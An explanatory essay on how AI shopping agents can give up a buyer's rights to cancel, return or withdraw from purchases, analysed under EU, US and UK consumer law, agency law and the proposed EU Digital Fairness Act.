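# When an AI agent may trade away its principal's right to reconsider

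## What an agent can give up when it accepts terms

AI shopping agents are programs that look for a product, accept the seller's terms and pay on behalf of a person. The terms often determine whether that person can later cancel, return the goods or leave the contract after a change of mind. Many sellers offer both a flexible version of a purchase and a cheaper one that the buyer cannot undo. An agent instructed to find a good deal will repeatedly come across the cheaper version.

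Suppose a traveller asks an agent to book a room near the station in Lyon for one night next month, for at most €200. The agent finds a suitable room at €200 with free cancellation, which means the traveller can cancel before a deadline and get a full refund. The hotel also offers the same room at a non-refundable rate of €170, which the traveller must pay even if they don't turn up. The traveller said nothing about cancellation, so both rates fit the instruction. If the agent books the cheaper one, the traveller saves €30 but gives up the right to cancel for a refund, and may well not learn this until they have to call off the trip.

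The words for the roles in this story come from the law on human go-betweens such as brokers. The traveller is the principal, the person for whom an agent acts and who has to honour what the agent validly agrees to. The AI system is the agent. Its authority is its power to bind the principal, which comes from the principal's own words or conduct. "Book me a room for at most €200" plainly authorises the agent to spend €170 of the traveller's money, but it is much less clear whether it authorises the agent to give up free cancellation. Even some basic legal questions are unsettled when the agent is software. Busch (2026), in *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, asks EU policy-makers to clarify whether contracts that people conclude through AI agents are valid.

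### How much AI agents buy, and who is watching

Agents place far more orders than they did a year ago, but they still account for a tiny share of online shopping. Forter, a company that screens orders for fraud, keeps a running count of Black Friday and Cyber Monday orders. Its *Agentic BFCM* (2026) put agent orders between 26 and 30 November at 197 times their level in the 2025 peak season. The count includes only orders that an agent itself placed, not purchases where a shopper clicked through from a chatbot.

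A multiple like that mostly reflects how small the base was. The payments company Stripe recorded about $20 million in agent orders from Black Friday to Cyber Monday, as Landymore (2026) reported in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*, citing the New York Times. That is about 0.05% of the $40 billion in payments of all kinds that Stripe handled over the same weekend a year earlier. But the number of agents able to pay is climbing quickly. Link, Stripe's consumer wallet, served about 70 in September and about 200 by mid-October, according to Konrad's *Data* (2026).

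Agents place fairly large orders. Forter puts the average agent order this season at $218, compared with $98 when people buy directly, and 28% of agent orders exceed $200. Travel orders average $509, and non-refundable prices are most common in travel. A request for information can also turn into a booking quite easily. Yang's *Why Shopping Agents Are a Security and Payments Headache* describes a venture capitalist who asked the agent Instinct to look up hotels on Booking.com and was told it could also fill in the booking form.

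Purchases that no person approves are rarer still. Meta's agent Muse placed 53% of the agent orders that Forter saw in the week to 29 November, and Stripe says Muse users who pay through Link approve the total of every purchase in the chat. Grok and Instinct, which placed another 25% between them, can also pay through Link, and Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay* describes how the person reviews each request. In mid-November, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) announced a payment method with a security check on every purchase. Steele (2026) explained in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that users review the items and the total, pick a card and approve with something like a face or fingerprint scan. So a person probably approves most agent purchases before they go through at the moment.

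The clearest exception is a feature from Amazon. A shopper can tell its assistant to buy a pair of headphones once they cost $75 or less, and the assistant buys them when the price drops, without asking again. When the trade outlet Modern Retail tried the feature for *Amazon's shopping bot Rufus can now automatically buy products for you*, the user ticked an "Auto Buy" box once, at the start, and the fine print allowed 24 hours to cancel before shipping. Techlicious describes the same 24-hour period for the assistant, now called Alexa for Shopping. Amazon replaced approval at the moment of purchase with a short chance to reconsider afterward, which is sensible if the shopper sees the notification in time.

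Fully autonomous buying is not readily available in Britain, largely because payment rules require active consent at the point of sale, as Downes explains in *I'm a consumer rights expert, here's what you should know*, for the consumer organisation Which?. Elsewhere, OpenAI expects people eventually to delegate purchases within limits on spending, category or time, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026), and Stripe plans to let people choose when an agent can act without asking again.

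Shoppers are less keen, although the figures depend a good deal on the wording of the question:

- 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task but only 23% trust it to handle transactions, according to Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*.
- Gartner (2026) asked 322 US consumers in January about letting AI make the purchase decision, and willingness peaked at 11%, for cheap things like household supplies.
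- Among the youngest adults, 27% told the polling firm Ipsos that they would let an agent choose and buy without approval, as Practical Ecommerce reported.
- In surveys for the logistics company Radial, which Chain Store Age covered, 53% wanted to approve any purchase first and 39% wanted to be able to review or cancel without penalty.

A person can approve an agent's purchase without seeing its terms. Stripe's developer guide, *Enable agents to spend*, lists what an agent can put on the approval screen: the amount, the seller, a free-text explanation of at least 100 characters, and optional lines for items, tax, shipping, gift wrap and tips. The screen has no dedicated field for cancellation or refund terms. The agent could mention them in the explanation, but the guide only requires the item, the seller and the reason for buying. The traveller could therefore approve a Lyon hotel at €170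 without ever seeing the word "non-refundable", which is on the hotel web page that only the agent reads. Forter found that 80% of agent orders in the week of 23 November went through ordinary store web pages like this one, where the agent fills in the forms itself, up from 15% in early September.

### Rights that need no reason

A right to reconsider is any power to undo or leave a contract because of a change of mind, without having to show a fault. Buyers get such rights from several sources, and the source of a right matters.

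Some rights to reconsider come from statute. In the EU, a person who buys a lamp online can usually return it within 14 days without giving a reason. Lawyers call this a right of withdrawal and the 14 days a cooling-off period. The right has exceptions, including hotel rooms booked for fixed dates, so the traveller in Lyon has only the cancellation rights the hotel chooses to offer.

The hotel offers contractual cancellation. The €200 rate includes a promise to refund the buyer if they cancel by a deadline the hotel set, and the buyer has that promise because they chose that rate. Amazon's 24-hour cancellation period is also contractual, but every auto-buy customer gets it.

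A shop's return policy is a standing offer to take goods back, often on better terms than the law demands. Nobody selects it at checkout or pays for it separately, so an agent comparing two shops on price may not look at it at all. The policies vary a lot, and many retailers now charge for returns, as Downes points out. A jacket that costs €5 less at a shop with an €8 return fee is the cheaper jacket only if it fits. (The line between a return policy and a contractual right is blurry, since a policy that the shop advertises at the time of sale will often become part of the contract.)

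Unlike these other rights, the right to end a subscription mostly affects future payments. Cancelling a streaming service in June stops the July payment but doesn't refund the payments from January to June. The cheaper, less flexible option usually has a minimum term, such as twelve months at €8 a month instead of a month-by-month plan at €10.

### Remedies that need one

A buyer who accepts a non-refundable rate gives up a refund for a change of mind, but the seller must normally still deliver what it sold. If the room in Lyon is uninhabitable, or the hotel lied about its location, the traveller can generally claim against the hotel even at the €170 rate. The law also releases some people who entered a contract by mistake, but the conditions are narrow, and a buyer who simply misjudged what they needed seldom meets them.

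A typical agent error leaves the buyer with a good product that the buyer did not want. Wahba reported that when Visa had 22 agents make 15 shopping trips each, for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, only 57% of the trips led to a suitable purchase or suggestion. Many agents failed to ask obvious questions, such as whether the television had to work for gaming. A television that is no good for games but matches its description has no defect, and the shop misrepresented nothing, so the buyer can return it only under a right to reconsider. An agent that gives up this right therefore removes the buyer's protection against the agent's misunderstandings as well as against the buyer's own second thoughts.

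A card chargeback cannot restore a right to cancel that the agent has given away. In a chargeback, the buyer's bank takes the payment back from the seller under the card network's rules, on listed grounds such as fraud or goods that never arrived. A change of mind is not one of them. A chargeback can help enforce a right the buyer already has, for example when a traveller cancels a €200 room in time and the hotel keeps the money.

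Arguing that the agent made a mistake doesn't help much either. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* reports that banks treat a purchase by an agent that the customer authorised as the customer's own responsibility. It names American Express as the only card provider offering protection against incorrect AI purchases. Part of the difficulty is evidence, because a bank may see what the agent spent but not what the shopper allowed. Bankers and lawyers discussed this problem at a November conference covered in PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026). The grounds for a dispute also differ between credit and debit cards. In Britain, Downes adds, nobody yet knows whether chargeback or Section 75, the statutory credit card protection, applies to purchases within an AI platform.

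### Four ways to lose the right

**Choosing an offer without a right to cancel.** An agent that books the €170 room passes over the offer that included a right to cancel, and saves the traveller €30. Strictly speaking, the traveller gives up nothing, because they never had that right. The loss is hard to notice because a low price looks like a job well done, and an agent that sorts offers by price may make a choice about cancellation without identifying it as one.

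**Ticking a waiver.** A waiver is the act of giving up a right that one already holds or is about to acquire. Suppose the principal wants to start an online course tonight. The checkout page has a box for agreeing to immediate access and accepting the loss of the 14-day right of withdrawal. The agent ticks it because the order will not go through otherwise. The principal gets the course two weeks sooner than a cautious seller would have released it, but usually gets no money for the waiver. The seller keeps a record of the tick, while the principal has at best a line in a confirmation email. Busch notes that EU law requires consumers to acknowledge explicitly that an order obliges them to pay, and that it is unsettled whether an agent can do this for them. The same doubt seems to apply to the waiver box.

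**Exchanging it later.** Suppose the agent booked the flexible room after all, and the trip falls through. The traveller tells the agent to sort it out. The hotel's website offers either €200 back on the card or €220 in credit, valid for a year, and the agent takes the credit because it is the larger amount. This loss is the easiest to notice, because the traveller asked for the cancellation and will look for the result. What the agent gets in exchange is also the easiest to overrate, because the credit may be worth almost nothing to someone with no plans to go back to Lyon.

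**Letting the deadline pass.** The principal orders boots through an agent, finds them too tight, and on day ten asks the agent to return them. The agent requests a label and waits for the shop to answer. On day fifteen the shop refuses because the deadline has passed. The principal gets nothing in exchange for the lost right. Because there was no box to tick or screen to approve, the principal may notice the loss only when the refund fails to appear on a card statement. Even a careful approval step at the time of purchase does not prevent this.

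These differences make it hard to write one rule for agents. An agent told never to tick a waiver won't sign away the withdrawal period on the online course, but it will still book non-refundable €170 rooms and miss return deadlines. Requiring the agent to always keep the right to cancel would prevent more of these losses, but the traveller would then pay €30 extra for every booking, even for trips that were never in doubt.

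Whether the agent should have taken the €170 room depends on three further questions. Can a buyer give up this right at all, or does the law preserve it whatever the buyer agrees to? If a buyer can give it up, may this agent do so when its instruction mentioned only a room and a price? And if the agent may, is what the traveller gets in return worth losing the right?

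## Which rights to cancel or withdraw the law lets a buyer give up

Whether a buyer's agreement to give up a right takes effect depends on where the right comes from. The buyer keeps some rights whatever they sign or tick, such as the 14 days to return a lamp ordered online in the EU. Other rights end only when the buyer does what the law prescribes. A person who wants to watch a film tonight, for example, must consent to immediate access and acknowledge that this ends the right of withdrawal. The rest are ordinary contract terms, like the free cancellation that comes with the €200 room in Lyon, and the buyer can trade them for whatever the seller will give.

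### The EU's 14 days

The main text is the Consumer Rights Directive of 2011, which every EU country has written into its own law. Its Article 9 grants the 14-day right of withdrawal for contracts that consumers make at a distance (including most online shopping) or away from the trader's premises (such as on their own doorstep). The 14 days run from delivery for goods and from the day of the contract for services and digital content. Article 10 extends the period by up to 12 months if the trader fails to tell the consumer about the right.

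Withdrawing can still cost the principal money. Suppose the principal paid €60 for a lamp and €15 for express delivery, when standard delivery cost €5. Under Articles 13 and 14, the shop must refund €65, and the principal usually pays the return postage. The shop can also deduct money if the principal did more with the lamp than was needed to try it out. It must send the refund to the original means of payment unless the principal expressly agrees otherwise, so it can't simply give store credit instead. An agent that clicks "credit" on the returns page may be giving that agreement.

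Under Article 25, consumers "may not waive" the rights that the directive gives them, and a contract term that directly or indirectly restricts those rights does not bind them. If a shop sells the lamp for €55 to anyone who ticks "no returns", a buyer who ticks the box can still send the lamp back. A shop that knows this has no good reason to offer the discount, which is probably partly why non-refundable discounts are common for hotel rooms and rare for lamps.

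However, the directive only protects consumers who buy from traders, and an agent looking for a low price can leave its scope without noticing. The cheapest listing on a marketplace may come from a private seller, who doesn't have to give the buyer 14 days to withdraw. A lower price may require a business account, so that the principal no longer buys as a consumer. The agent may also reserve a coat online for the principal to buy in the shop, and EU law gives no right to return an ordinary shop purchase after a change of mind. Article 25 doesn't help in any of these cases, because the buyer has no right of withdrawal that could be waived.

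### Purchases that carry no right, or lose it along the way

Article 16 lists the exceptions to the 14 days. These are the ones an agent is most likely to meet:

| Purchase | When the right of withdrawal ends |
|---|---|
| Hotel room, hire car, catering or concert ticket for a fixed date | The buyer never has it |
| Goods made to the buyer's specification, such as an engraved ring | The buyer never has it |
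| Food and other goods that spoil quickly | The buyer never has it |
| Goods whose price follows a financial market, such as gold | The buyer never has it |
| Sealed goods that are unfit for return for hygiene reasons once open | When the buyer breaks the seal |
| Music, films or software on a sealed disc | When the buyer breaks the seal |
| A paid service, such as a translation | When the trader finishes the work, if the buyer agreed to an early start and acknowledged the loss |
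| Paid digital content, such as a film download | When supply begins, if the buyer consented and acknowledged the loss and the trader confirmed it |

The hotel exception exists because a hotel sets a room aside for a particular night and may not be able to fill it again. In *CTS Eventim* (2022), a case about a concert ticket bought from an agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that the exception still applies to bookings made through an intermediary, as long as the organiser would bear the financial risk of a withdrawal.

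A buyer can also lose the right to withdraw by choosing a custom option. In the *Möbel Kraft* case of 2020, a customer ordered a fitted kitchen at a trade fair and backed out before anyone had started building it. The Court ruled that the exception for custom goods still applied. An agent that accepts free engraving on an €80 pen may therefore give up the principal's right to return it, and an agent that compares offers by price and extras would count the engraving as a pure gain.

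The Court has been more generous to buyers about hygiene. In *slewo* (2019), it held that a buyer could return a mattress after removing its protective film, because a seller can clean a mattress for resale, just as it can clean clothes that someone has tried on.

These withdrawal rules don't cover passenger transport, so a European who buys a train or plane ticket online doesn't get 14 days to withdraw either. But under the Package Travel Directive, a traveller can cancel a package holiday before departure for a reasonable fee, and can't waive this right. An agent that books a flight and a hotel separately to save a few euros may give up its principal's right to cancel without seeing any notice that it is doing so.

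### Content and services that start at once

The most common lawful waiver online is the checkbox for immediate access to digital content. For paid content, Article 16 requires the consumer to expressly consent, in advance, to supply starting within the 14-day withdrawal period, and to acknowledge that this ends the right of withdrawal. The trader must send a confirmation of the contract that records both. If any of these conditions is not met, the consumer can still withdraw and owes nothing for the content already supplied.

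Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act Series Topic 4 Digital Subscriptions* describes such waivers as common in streaming and gaming. They are often perfectly reasonable. Someone who can download a film, watch it and get the money back has a free cinema, and no seller would release the film before day 15 on those terms. (Whether an AI agent can give the consent on the buyer's behalf is a separate problem, which belongs to the law of authority.)

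Services follow a different rule, so the principal's rights depend on what kind of online course they wanted to start tonight. A package of downloadable recorded lessons looks like digital content, so a valid tick ends the right to withdraw as soon as supply begins. A course with live teaching and marked homework looks like a service. If the principal asks for a service to start straight away, they keep the right until the trader has provided all of it, but if they withdraw before then, they pay for the part they have received. Leaving a ten-week, €300 course after one week would cost roughly €30. In doubtful cases, EU legislators have asked for the service rules to apply.

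In the 2020 *PE Digital* case, the Court of Justice decided how much a buyer owes for a partly used service. A woman bought a 12-month membership of a dating site for €523.95 and withdrew after four days, and the company tried to keep €392.96. The Court held that the charge should normally be proportional to the share of the period that has passed, which for four days comes to less than €6. A company can charge more for a part it has delivered in full only if the contract gave that part a separate price.

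### One withdrawal right for a free trial

In October 2023, the Court of Justice decided in *Sofatutor* when the 14 days begin if a contract starts with a free trial. Sofatutor, a learning platform for school pupils, offered 30 days free, after which the contract became a paid subscription unless the customer ended it. An Austrian consumer association argued that customers should get a new right of withdrawal when the paid period began and at each automatic renewal.

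The Court held that the consumer has the right only once, at the start of the contract, provided the trader explains clearly and explicitly at sign-up that the subscription will cost money after the free period. If the trader doesn't, the consumer gets a new right of withdrawal when the free period ends.

This is awkward when an agent does the signing up. Suppose it signs the principal up on 1 March for a 30-day trial, followed by a year at €10 a month, and the sign-up page states the price clearly. The right of withdrawal ends in mid-March, halfway through the trial, when the principal has no reason to think about it. They can still cancel for free until the trial ends, but only because the contract, like Sofatutor's, allows it. After that, they may be committed to paying €120. The clear explanation that protects the trader was given to the agent rather than the principal.

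### The withdrawal button

Since 19 June 2026, traders that take orders through a website or app have had to provide a withdrawal function on the same site or app. Article 11a requires a clearly labelled link or button that stays available for the whole withdrawal period, a short statement identifying the consumer and the contract, and a second button to confirm. The trader must then send an acknowledgement showing the date and time. The statement is in time if the consumer submits it before the withdrawal period ends.

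According to Euro Weekly News' *The EU is about to make cancelling online purchases much easier* (2026), the withdrawal function does not create new rights, and its dated acknowledgement could be useful in a dispute. The European Parliament and Council introduced the function in *Directive (EU) 2023/2673* (2023), explaining in the recitals that leaving a contract should be as easy as making one. Consumers shouldn't have to download an app to withdraw from a contract made on a website, or identify themselves again if they have already logged in. The confirmation step is meant to prevent accidental withdrawals.

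The withdrawal button could have prevented the loss on the boots, which the agent failed to return in time. Article 11 requires an unequivocal statement that the consumer is withdrawing, and the agent's request for a label might not count. If the agent had used the button on day ten, the principal would have had another 14 days to post the boots, however slowly the shop replied. This loss is now quite easy to prevent, at least when the seller is subject to EU law, and an agent that shops in Europe should be able to use the button.

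EU law has no comparable general right to leave a subscription once the 14 days are over, though some countries have one. In Germany, a consumer subscription that renews automatically after its first term must let the customer leave on a month's notice, so an agent can commit a German principal to a long first term but not to a second. Websites that sell subscriptions there must also have a cancellation button.

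### The United States

American federal law gives no general right to return an online purchase. A shopper in Ohio who orders a lamp has only the shop's return policy and whatever state law adds. An agent that picks a cheaper shop with a stricter policy therefore makes a binding trade of return rights for a lower price, which it would not do in the EU. The federal rights that exist are narrow, but two of them have the strictest waiver requirements in consumer law.

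The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the Cooling-Off Rule, which lets buyers cancel certain in-person sales until midnight on the third business day after the sale. It covers sales of $25 or more at the buyer's home and $130 or more at temporary places such as hotel rooms and fairgrounds. It doesn't apply to sales made entirely online, by post or by telephone. A seller can't put a waiver in the contract. Buyers can give up the right only if they contacted the seller first, need the goods or service for an immediate personal emergency, and give the seller a dated, signed statement that describes the emergency and waives the right to cancel. The statement must be in the buyer's own handwriting, so a printed waiver doesn't count. For example, a buyer whose boiler has burst in January can use this exception to have it replaced the same day.

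Regulation Z, which implements the Truth in Lending Act, has a similar rule for loans secured by a person's home. The borrower can rescind most such loans, other than the mortgage used to buy the home, until midnight on the third business day after the closing or after receiving the required notice and disclosures, whichever is later. The borrower can waive this right for a genuine personal financial emergency, in a dated written statement that describes the emergency and is signed by everyone entitled to rescind. The regulation prohibits printed waiver forms, with narrow exceptions.

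These formalities filter out casual consent. A person who has to write out why they can't wait three days will notice that they are giving something up, and will probably do it only if they really can't wait. An agent could easily tick a checkbox, but it can't supply the handwriting these formalities require.

The US Department of Transportation requires airlines either to hold a reservation at the quoted fare for 24 hours without payment or to let the customer cancel within 24 hours without penalty, if the customer books at least a week before departure. The rule covers non-refundable fares, and a traveller can't bargain it away with the airline. But it applies to airlines and not to travel agencies, so a third-party website needn't offer the same grace period. If an agent finds a flight for $400 on the airline's site and books it for $392 on a site with no such policy, the principal saves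 $8 but may lose a full day in which to change their mind.

The FTC's "click to cancel" rule, adopted in October 2024 to require sellers to make cancelling a subscription as simple as signing up, is not in force. A federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025, days before its main provisions were due to apply, because the FTC had skipped a preliminary economic analysis that the law requires for costly rules. The FTC has since restarted the rulemaking from an early stage. A 2010 statute, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, still requires clear terms, informed consent and a simple way to stop recurring charges. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC claims under that statute over how it enrolled Prime members and made it hard for them to cancel. Several states, including California, have their own automatic renewal laws.

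### The United Kingdom

After leaving the EU, Britain kept the 14-day right to cancel. The Consumer Contracts Regulations 2013 contain much the same right and exceptions as EU law, including the exception for digital content, which requires the buyer's express consent and acknowledgement. The hotel room and the film download are therefore treated the same way in Britain as in the EU. British law does not include the EU's new withdrawal button.

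Parliament went further on subscriptions. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, a subscriber would get 14 days to cancel at the start and another 14 days when a free or discounted trial turns into a full-price contract, or when a contract renews for a year or more. Traders would also have to send reminders and make it easy to leave. The Austrian association asked for something close to this in *Sofatutor* and didn't get it. The government has postponed the start from spring 2026 to autumn 2026 at the earliest. Until the provisions take effect, a British subscriber has to rely on the 2013 rules and the contract.

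### The Commission's proposals of November 2026

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a package that would change EU rules on subscriptions and regulate shopping agents directly for the first time. It is not yet law, because the European Parliament and the national governments in the Council still have to agree on a text. The main part, the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), would replace the existing directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in all 27 EU countries. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the regulation would apply 12 months after entering into force, a short time for a law that requires so many websites to change. Breaking any of its new digital rules would automatically count as an unfair practice, and in some cross-border cases the Commission could impose fines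 of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026) reported that the proposal would make digital subscriptions easier to cancel and tackle unwanted automatic renewals. The largest change is for free trials. *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026), a collection of expert reactions, describes a rule under which the consumer is reminded when the trial ends and a paid contract follows only if they expressly confirm it. That would go well beyond *Sofatutor*, because a principal who forgets about a trial would lose the service instead of becoming a paying customer, as happens today.

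Busch sees a gap, however, because the rule covers only free trials. A seller could charge €1 for the first month and keep the old system. An agent looking for cheap offers would find plenty of those, so if Parliament leaves the gap open, agents may well lead people into the trials the rule was supposed to fix. Even with a free trial, if the agent presses the confirmation button because it was told to "keep my subscriptions running", the principal is no better protected than without the rule.

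The rules on shopping agents are in Article 26. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) explains that it applies to businesses that offer consumers software able to make contracts for them, whether the software belongs to a shop or buys from many shops. On first use, the consumer would have to choose one of three settings:

- the agent asks before every contract;
- the agent asks only before certain contracts, which the consumer defines by criteria such as a maximum price;
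- the agent never asks.

The consumer could change the setting at any time. According to Dolejš in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, the provider would also have to confirm the choice in a lasting form such as an email. Dolejš adds that the rules would cover an agent even if its user approves every purchase. When the agent asks for approval, it would first have to show key information, including the price and the trader's identity.

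In the Lyon booking, a traveller who chooses "ask me above €200" would not be asked about the non-refundable €170 room, because the limit checks only the price. The traveller could presumably add "ask me before anything non-refundable", since the consumer sets the criteria, but they would have to think of it. The Commission's obvious example is price, and a default menu that offered only price would leave most people without a warning about irreversible purchases, as today's approval screens do.

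One clause might cover more of these bookings. If the agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract, or has another conflict of interest with the seller, the agent would have to disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation, whatever setting the consumer chose. Booking sites commonly earn commission from hotels. An agent whose provider does too would have to ask about the €170 room, but because of the commission rather than the refund terms.

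The Commission also writes in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, that using an agent does not waive consumer rights, even for someone who chose never to be asked. This fits with Article 25 of the existing directive, under which the principal keeps the 14-day right of withdrawal for a lamp that an agent bought. But recitals only guide interpretation, and this one can't give the principal a right that Article 16 withholds, so the hotel room stays non-refundable. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the proposal protects people enough where AI agents are concerned.

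Article 26 excludes financial services, and Article 27 would relax some information duties when software acts on both sides of a deal. Relaxing those duties may save a lot of unnecessary paperwork. It could also do harm if the omitted information includes the cancellation terms, because an agent can't protect a right to cancel without information about it.

The Simplification Directive, which the Commission proposed alongside the better-known Act, would amend the Consumer Rights Directive. The Commission describes the changes as targeted, reducing paperwork for traders while keeping consumers protected. Because the Consumer Rights Directive contains the existing 14-day withdrawal period, its exceptions and the ban on waivers, people who build shopping agents have at least as much reason to follow the proposal through Parliament as to follow the Act.

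### Should these rights be mandatory at all?

Legislators gave two reasons for the right of withdrawal. People who buy on their doorstep may be surprised or under pressure, and people who buy at a distance can't see the goods. When they added the withdrawal button, they also pointed out that distance buyers can't get explanations in person. These reasons support having the right, but making it mandatory needs a further argument. The usual argument is that if buyers could waive the right, sellers would soon put a waiver in their standard terms. Every checkout would make buyers tick a box before they could order, and hardly anybody would read it. A doorstep salesperson who can pressure someone into buying can also pressure them into waiving the right.

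In *The Right to Withdraw in Contract Law*, Ben-Shahar and Posner (2011) treat the right as a trade-off. Buyers learn whether a product suits them by having it at home, but the product loses value in the meantime. A lamp taken out of its box may lose a little value, and a wedding dress a lot. The best rule depends on how much the buyer still has to learn and how quickly the goods lose value, so a legislator who sets one withdrawal period for almost everything will often get it wrong. They argue that in much of this area of law, the right should be a default that the parties can change.

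In *Why Withdrawal Rights?*, Eidenmüller (2011) supports a mandatory right of withdrawal for doorstep sales, because a buyer who signs under pressure can't be trusted to choose freely about waiving the right either. For distance sales, Eidenmüller prefers an optional right, with consumers able to choose between buying with a right of withdrawal and buying without one at a lower price.

A made-up example shows what is at stake. Suppose 100 people buy the lamp, 20 return it, and each return costs the shop €10. The shop loses €200 and adds €2 to everyone's price. The 80 people who keep their lamps are paying for the 20 who don't, and many of them would prefer a cheaper lamp without the right. (People use these rights less often than one might expect, which makes the cost per buyer smaller and the benefit smaller too.)

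But the price of an optional right rises above €2 as buyers opt out. If the 60 people who are surest about the lamp opt out, the cost of the same 20 returns falls on the other 40, who pay €5 each. Some of those 40 then opt out too. With 25 left, the right costs €8, which is hardly worth paying for a €60 lamp. The people who lose most are those who weren't planning to return anything but might have needed to. Shops do offer generous return policies voluntarily, so this doesn't always happen, but a mandatory right prevents it.

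AI agents both strengthen and weaken Eidenmüller's case. An agent can read both sets of terms in a second, which partly answers the old objection that buyers don't read them. It also doesn't face a persistent salesperson at the door. But the choice between a lamp with a right to withdraw and a cheaper one without it only works if whoever chooses knows how likely the principal is to return the lamp, and an agent that sorts by price will always pick the one without the right. The principal may also have seen even less of the goods than other remote buyers do, perhaps not even a photograph. For now, the mandatory right seems the better rule for goods that people buy through agents, but the case for changing it would be considerably stronger if agents asked their principals how likely they were to return a purchase.

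### When the agent accepts a waiver that has no effect

If an agent buys the €55 lamp and ticks "I give up my right to return this item", the tick has no effect on the principal's rights under EU law. The sale stands, and the principal can still withdraw within 14 days of delivery and get the €55 back. If the shop said only that it didn't accept returns, it has probably failed in its duty to explain the right, in which case the principal may have up to 12 months longer to withdraw.

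The same applies to a waiver that goes further than the law allows. If the page for the live online course says that starting tonight ends the right of withdrawal immediately, the agent can't end it by ticking the box, because the right to withdraw from a service lasts until the trader has finished providing it. The principal can withdraw after a week and pay only for that week.

In practice, the principal can still lose the money. The shop may refuse the return and point to the ticked box. More likely, the principal never tries, because the agent reported "final sale, no returns" and they have no reason to doubt it. An agent that repeats a void term as though it were valid helps the seller avoid the return. It should instead report something like "The shop says no returns, but you can return this until the 19th." If the shop refuses, the agent can send the withdrawal statement anyway and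 keep proof that it did.

An agent that has learned that Europeans get 14 days to withdraw can also make the opposite mistake. It books the €170 room, assumes that "non-refundable" has no legal effect, just as it would have none on the sale of a lamp, and tells the traveller not to worry. That error costs €170. An agent that can't tell which kind of term it is facing should assume the waiver is valid when deciding whether to accept it, but treat it as possibly void if the principal later wants their money back.

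## Whether permission to buy includes permission to waive

The no-refund term on the €170 room in Lyon is valid, so it applies if the traveller agreed to it. But the traveller never saw the term, and the agent accepted it while acting on an instruction to book a room near the station for one night, up to a maximum price. Courts have long dealt with this problem when brokers, lawyers or relatives acted for someone else, and their rulings are a reasonable starting point for software agents.

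A principal may complain that the contract doesn't bind them because the agent had no power to make it. A separate complaint is that the agent served them badly. A broker can bind a client to a contract and still owe the client compensation for making it, so a court could hold the traveller to the €170 booking and also think that the agent did a poor job.

### How an agent binds its principal

American courts usually start from the definitions in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006). The Institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, and its Restatements summarise case law. They aren't statutes, but courts often cite them.

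An agent has actual authority when, at the moment of acting, it reasonably believes, based on what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it to act that way. The authority is express where the principal spelled it out and implied where it covers steps the principal didn't mention. It extends to acts "necessary or incidental" to the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them. Open Casebook, a library of free law textbooks, uses the example of a request to repair a car's brakes. The request plainly covers using a half-inch socket but not opening a laboratory to develop new braking technology. Ordering parts is somewhere in between.

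Apparent authority protects the seller. It exists when the seller reasonably believes that the agent has permission and can trace that belief to something the principal did. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) distinguishes it from actual authority, which depends on the agent's belief rather than the seller's. *Apparent Agency*, a model jury instruction from the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, makes clear that an agent can't create apparent authority just by announcing that it has permission.

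If the traveller had told the agent to book only refundable rooms, the agent would have had no actual authority to book the €170 room. But the hotel never saw that instruction, and the traveller had given the agent a card and a login, so the hotel could argue that it had every reason to accept the booking. Often the hotel won't know that software filled in the form. Under the Restatement's rule for human agents, a principal can't rely on private limits even when the other side didn't know the principal existed. A court would probably be no more lenient with a traveller whose software booked in the traveller's own name.

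A principal who learns of an unauthorised contract can ratify it (adopt it afterwards) by saying so or by behaving as though they accept it, for example by turning up at the hotel. The principal has to know the material facts, so a traveller who answers "great, thanks" to the message "Booked, €170" hasn't knowingly adopted a no-refund term that the message left out. The principal also has to adopt the whole contract or none of it, which means the traveller can't keep the €170 price and strike out the no-refund term that explains it.

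### From "buy it" to "accept every term"

A seller who wants to hold the principal to a waiver will probably argue like this:

1. The principal authorised the purchase.
2. Accepting the seller's terms is incidental to a purchase.
3. So the principal authorised every term.

The claim that the principal authorised the purchase is safest when the instruction fits only one purchase, as with "Order this lamp from this shop." "Book me a room for at most €200" fits the €170 booking and the €200 booking equally well, so it can't by itself show that the traveller authorised the cheaper one in particular.

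The claim about terms has good support. The American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) summarises *Dye v. Tamko*, in which some Florida homeowners hired roofers who ordered, opened and installed Tamko's shingles. Tamko had printed its purchase terms on the packaging, including an arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. The appeals court held the homeowners to the clause because accepting the terms was incidental to, and reasonably necessary for, buying and installing the shingles, and because the homeowners were treated as knowing what the roofers had notice of.

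The roofers couldn't have bought those shingles without Tamko's terms, but the hotel offered the same room with free cancellation on the same web page. The shopping agent had to accept the no-refund term only to get the lower price. This difference weakens the argument that a shopping agent can surely give up free cancellation on one hotel night if a roofer can give up access to the courts, arguably a bigger loss, by opening a package.

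The premises also don't support so broad a conclusion. Permission to accept the terms a purchase requires is narrower than permission to accept any term a seller adds. In a comment on the scope of actual authority, the Institute warns agents about acts whose legal consequences are "significant and separate from the transaction specifically directed by the principal". Its examples are pledging the principal's property as security and signing a confession of judgment, a document that lets a creditor win a lawsuit without a trial. An agent sent to buy a sofa on credit should check with its principal before signing a confession of judgment.

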